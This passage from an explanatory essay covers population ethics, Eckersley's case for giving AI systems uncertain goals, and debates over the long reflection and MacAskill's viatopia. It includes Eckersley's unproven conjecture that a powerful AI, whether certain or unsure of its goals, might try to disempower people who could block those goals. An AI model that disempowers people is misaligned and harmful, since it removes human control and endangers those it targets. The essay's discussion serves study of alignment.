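In a fourth future, Small without misery, everyone is at +90. In billions, it scores 900 instead of Small's 882 on the total view, 800 instead of 782 on the critical-level view, and 0 instead of -9 on the strict suffering-focused view. All three groups prefer it to Small, so nobody should choose Small if both are available. Small without misery and Vast remain unranked because the total-view voters prefer Vast. Small without misery and None are also unranked, because the suffering-focused voters are indifferent between them. A slightly looser rule would rank one future above another if some group prefers it and no group prefers the alternative, which would put Small without misery above None.

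Being unranked is different from being equally good. Suppose we raise just one of the miserable people in Small to +90. If Small and None had been equally good, this improvement would make Small better than None. But the suffering-focused voters would still prefer None, so the two futures stay unranked.

Under the strict rule, counting more views can never increase the number of outcomes we can compare, and it may reduce it. If even one sadist liked the misery in Small, the rule could not rank Small against its improved version. Harsanyi's filter for malice would exclude the sadist, but not somebody who opposes abolishing misery because the method would alter everyone's brain. The rule therefore gives useful results only if people first agree on which views are reasonable.

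### Eckersley's argument for uncertain goals

Programmers usually give an AI system an objective function, which scores every outcome and so ranks them all. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have one. Arrhenius's theorems show that every complete ranking of populations conflicts with some strong moral conviction. Eckersley thinks this matters even for a system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, because such a system trades off the length and quality of different people's lives and may affect their fertility.

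Eckersley considers several ways of keeping a complete ranking. The system could learn its goals from human supervisors, but they have the same conflicting convictions, which would show up in their choices between pairs of outcomes. It could use an exchange rate between total and average welfare, but a rate that seemed sensible for today's population might give the average almost no influence if technology allowed a much larger population. Or the programmers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley calls this irresponsible while there is no political consensus on which one to accept.

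Eckersley would build uncertainty into an AI system's goals. One method is a partial order, which can leave two outcomes unranked. Current systems tend to treat a supervisor who can't choose between two outcomes as either ignorant or indifferent. Eckersley adds a third possibility, that the supervisor is torn between aims that can't be traded off against each other.

He proves that leaving a single comparison open is never enough to escape a theorem of this kind. In the mere addition argument, for example, Q seems better than P, R better than Q, and P better than R. If we leave open only whether P is better than R, the other two judgements still imply that R is better than P. The same problem arises whichever comparison we leave open, so we must leave open at least two. So someone who agrees with Parfit that Q and R are imprecisely equal must also give up the claim that Q is better than P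 or the claim that P is better than R.

Eckersley's other method is to give the system probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. If a theorem shows that n conditions are incompatible, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating each condition must then add up to at least 1, so they can't all be below 1/n. For Arrhenius's five conditions, at least one must have at least a 20 per cent chance of being violated.

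Probabilities make it easier to act. In one of Eckersley's rules, the system picks at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best, favouring the likelier ones. In another, it takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks a human. If we treat the shares of voters in the running example as probabilities, Vast has a 40 per cent chance of being best and Small has 35. Under the first rule, with a minimum chance of 30 per cent, the system would choose Vast 53 per cent of the time and Small 47. Under the second, it would choose Vast if the required margin were 4 points and ask a human if it were 10.

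Eckersley also offers two unproven conjectures about power. The first is that a powerful agent certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, since they might get in its way. The second is that an agent with uncertain goals will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of goals. Even if the second conjecture is true, the exception could be important. An agent unsure whether to aim for Small or Vast would have reason to disempower anyone working towards None, because None would rule out both.

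### Choosing with gaps in the ranking

An agent with a partial order still needs a way to respond when its options are unranked. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, searching for a clearly better one, and researching the question further. He admits that none of these is ideal.

A series of permitted choices can also lead to a bad result. Suppose an AI is planning for Small without misery when somebody proposes Vast. The two are unranked, so the AI is permitted to switch. Somebody then proposes Small, which is unranked against Vast, so the AI is permitted to switch again. It has now exchanged Small without misery for Small, which all three groups consider worse.

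The AI could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. But its choices would then depend on its history. An AI that had been planning for Vast from the start could still switch to Small, even though both AIs would have the same ranking and face the same options.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because a system that picks at random each time might prepare for Vast one week and Small the next. Picking once and sticking to the result would prevent this, but the system would then behave as if it had been certain all along. Waiting for more information avoids both problems, as long as the options remain available.

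### The long reflection and viatopia

Some philosophers think that humanity as a whole should wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes three phases. First, people reduce the risk of extinction, or of any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, to a low level and keep it there. Then, in the long reflection, they work out what they truly want before taking bold steps that might be irreversible. Finally, they set about achieving humanity's potential. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes proposed lengths for the long reflection ranging from centuries to millions of years. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* discusses an interview in which MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable.

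MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is heading for something close to the best possible future. He thinks people can prepare for an excellent future without knowing what it looks like, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open.

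He contrasts aiming for a viatopia with aiming for a particular utopia, since past utopias often look appalling to later generations. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problems one by one, which may not help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low risks of catastrophe. A viatopia should also help people reflect, let better arguments win over time, and keep a wide variety of futures possible.

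A viatopia could take the form of a long reflection. Ord meant the long reflection to happen before anyone builds superintelligent AI, while MacAskill presents viatopia as a guide for the transition to superintelligence.

### What people would still have to decide

Supporters of the long reflection want to leave human enhancement undecided during it, according to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a forum post defending concern for the long-term future. But MacAskill also hoped that intellectually augmented people might take part. Stocker objects that humanity would then have changed itself before deciding whether it should.

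Space settlement raises a similar problem. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* recommends spending many centuries on reflection before spreading to the stars. This keeps Vast possible, but someone must forbid settlement for all that time. Allowing settlement would be riskier, since settlers who reached distant stars might be impossible to call back.

Decisions about population growth can't be postponed at all, because people will have some number of children during the reflection. If a population of 8 billion grew by 0.1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would reach about 175 trillion, more than 17 times the population of Vast. If it shrank by 0.1 per cent a year, only about 360,000 people would remain. Keeping the population steady is also a choice. If 10 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 80 years, about 1.25 trillion people would be born over the 10,000 years,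 125 times as many as live in Small.

Birth rates also affect who takes part in the debate. A group that has no children on principle would soon disappear unless it kept winning converts. MacAskill's book suggests treating migration to a society as some evidence that life there is better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical forum essay, imagines a childless society that is very slightly happier than one with many children and maintains its population with immigrants from it. Migration would make the childless society look better, even though it couldn't exist without the other one.

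The book also suggests that international rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. The essay asks how anyone could enforce such rules without atrocities if a country grew through births.

In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill leaves open some questions about viatopia, including how widely to distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have any, and when to make the major decisions. He compares the task to that of the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which he thinks fixed a way of deliberating rather than an outcome.

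### Whether keeping options open is neutral

Survival is especially important in these proposals because extinction is permanent, whereas people who survive can still choose later to have no descendants. Somebody unsure whether the future will be good might therefore want humanity to continue for now. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, another forum post, replies that in the worst futures people are very unlikely to be able or motivated to reflect carefully and stop having descendants.

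Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or -200, and that stopping is worth 0. If people would always stop in the bad case, continuing is worth 50 on average. If they would stop in only one bad case out of ten, continuing is worth -40 on average.

The suffering-focused voters also object to the suffering that would occur during the reflection. If one person in a hundred has a miserable life in that period, as in Small, 12.5 billion miserable people will live before anyone reaches a conclusion. To these voters, the wait alone is 125 times as bad as Small. If they want None, a very low risk of catastrophe is also not useful to them in the way MacAskill intends.

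One reply is that a society could abolish misery before it starts to reflect. The strict suffering-focused voters would then have no objection to the wait, however many people lived through it. This condition is demanding, because they would object again if even one person's welfare were below zero.

Second, None is probably not the alternative, because most people want humanity to continue and Gloor's minimal morality would forbid ending it against their will. If humanity is going to continue anyway, the suffering-focused voters have to compare careful futures with careless ones. They might do well to support reflection if it makes enormous amounts of suffering less likely.

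### What waiting costs

If humanity could last a billion years, 10,000 years is only 0.001 per cent of the time available. On the total view, a slightly better choice could be worth losing all the value of those years. The risk of extinction during the wait matters more. At one in a million a year, it adds up to about 1 per cent over 10,000 years, roughly a thousand times the share lost by waiting. This supports Ord's proposal to make humanity safe first.

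The delay looks different to people who would live and die during the reflection. Stocker estimates that about 500 generations would have to give up benefits, such as new technologies, for the sake of people far in the future. He quotes the 19th-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should be pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of people who don't yet exist can't justify such a sacrifice.

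*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that waiting could make people worse at thinking. Businesses and armies tend to fail when they misunderstand the world, but a philosopher can be wrong for a lifetime without noticing. Without economic growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and would have reason to use moral arguments against each other. The essay therefore proposes that humanity reflect while it grows and settles other galaxies. But this would allow the expansion that the long reflection is meant to postpone. The essay also admits that supporters of the long reflection may not intend to stop growth.

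Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, worries that people need more than time to judge well. He thinks they are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments. He proposes instead a long process of correcting these flaws, though it might fail. He hopes that people have somehow made moral progress over a very long period, and could make more if nobody gains the power to derail it.

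Ord replied in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thinks people should succeed if they remove the traps and allow enough time. Ord and Dai still disagree about the order. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because people could settle on the wrong values early or stop too soon out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the current emergencies first, and he expects most later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

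One commenter on Dai's post recommends starting with changes that almost everybody accepts, such as ending poverty. This is close to the unanimity rule. The commenter also suggests replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plants, but wonders whether almost everybody would accept even that.

### Who would enforce the wait

Hanson's main objection is to the power governments would need. Many small choices by ordinary people push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He argues that governments could prevent this for centuries only by coordinating far more closely and intrusively than they would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, which he thinks would deserve the name "world government".

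Stocker adds that some groups would have an incentive to break the agreement. If the first to settle the galaxy gain a great deal, each group has reason to leave before the others do, and the more likely others are to leave, the less a group gains by waiting. Stopping them might require authoritarian institutions, but whether to create those is one of the questions the reflection was supposed to answer.

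Ord has two replies. In *The Precipice*, he prefers the "bare minimum" of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. In his reply to Dai, he calls a ban on all new technology a straw man, and says that he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could meanwhile adopt other technologies, including risky ones they had assessed and judged worthwhile.

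This answers much of Hanson's objection, since ordinary life could go on changing. Living people would also lose less, because they could still benefit from most new medicine. But preventing space settlement for thousands of years would still require an authority able to stop every launch. And ordinary changes, such as smaller families, could still determine the size of humanity without any radical step.

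An authority that strong could become the danger. MacAskill tells Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, and would probably still have them after reflection. He prefers a coalition for a project to build superintelligence, because even five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each independently had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the same war or technology could affect all five countries.

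The reflection might also never end. Hanson expects people to get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. MacAskill wants the institutions of a viatopia to be hard to overturn, which would protect them from a coup but might make them hard to leave. A fixed end date would remove the small group's veto, but if people disagreed when it arrived, they would still have to vote, add up their preferences or bargain.
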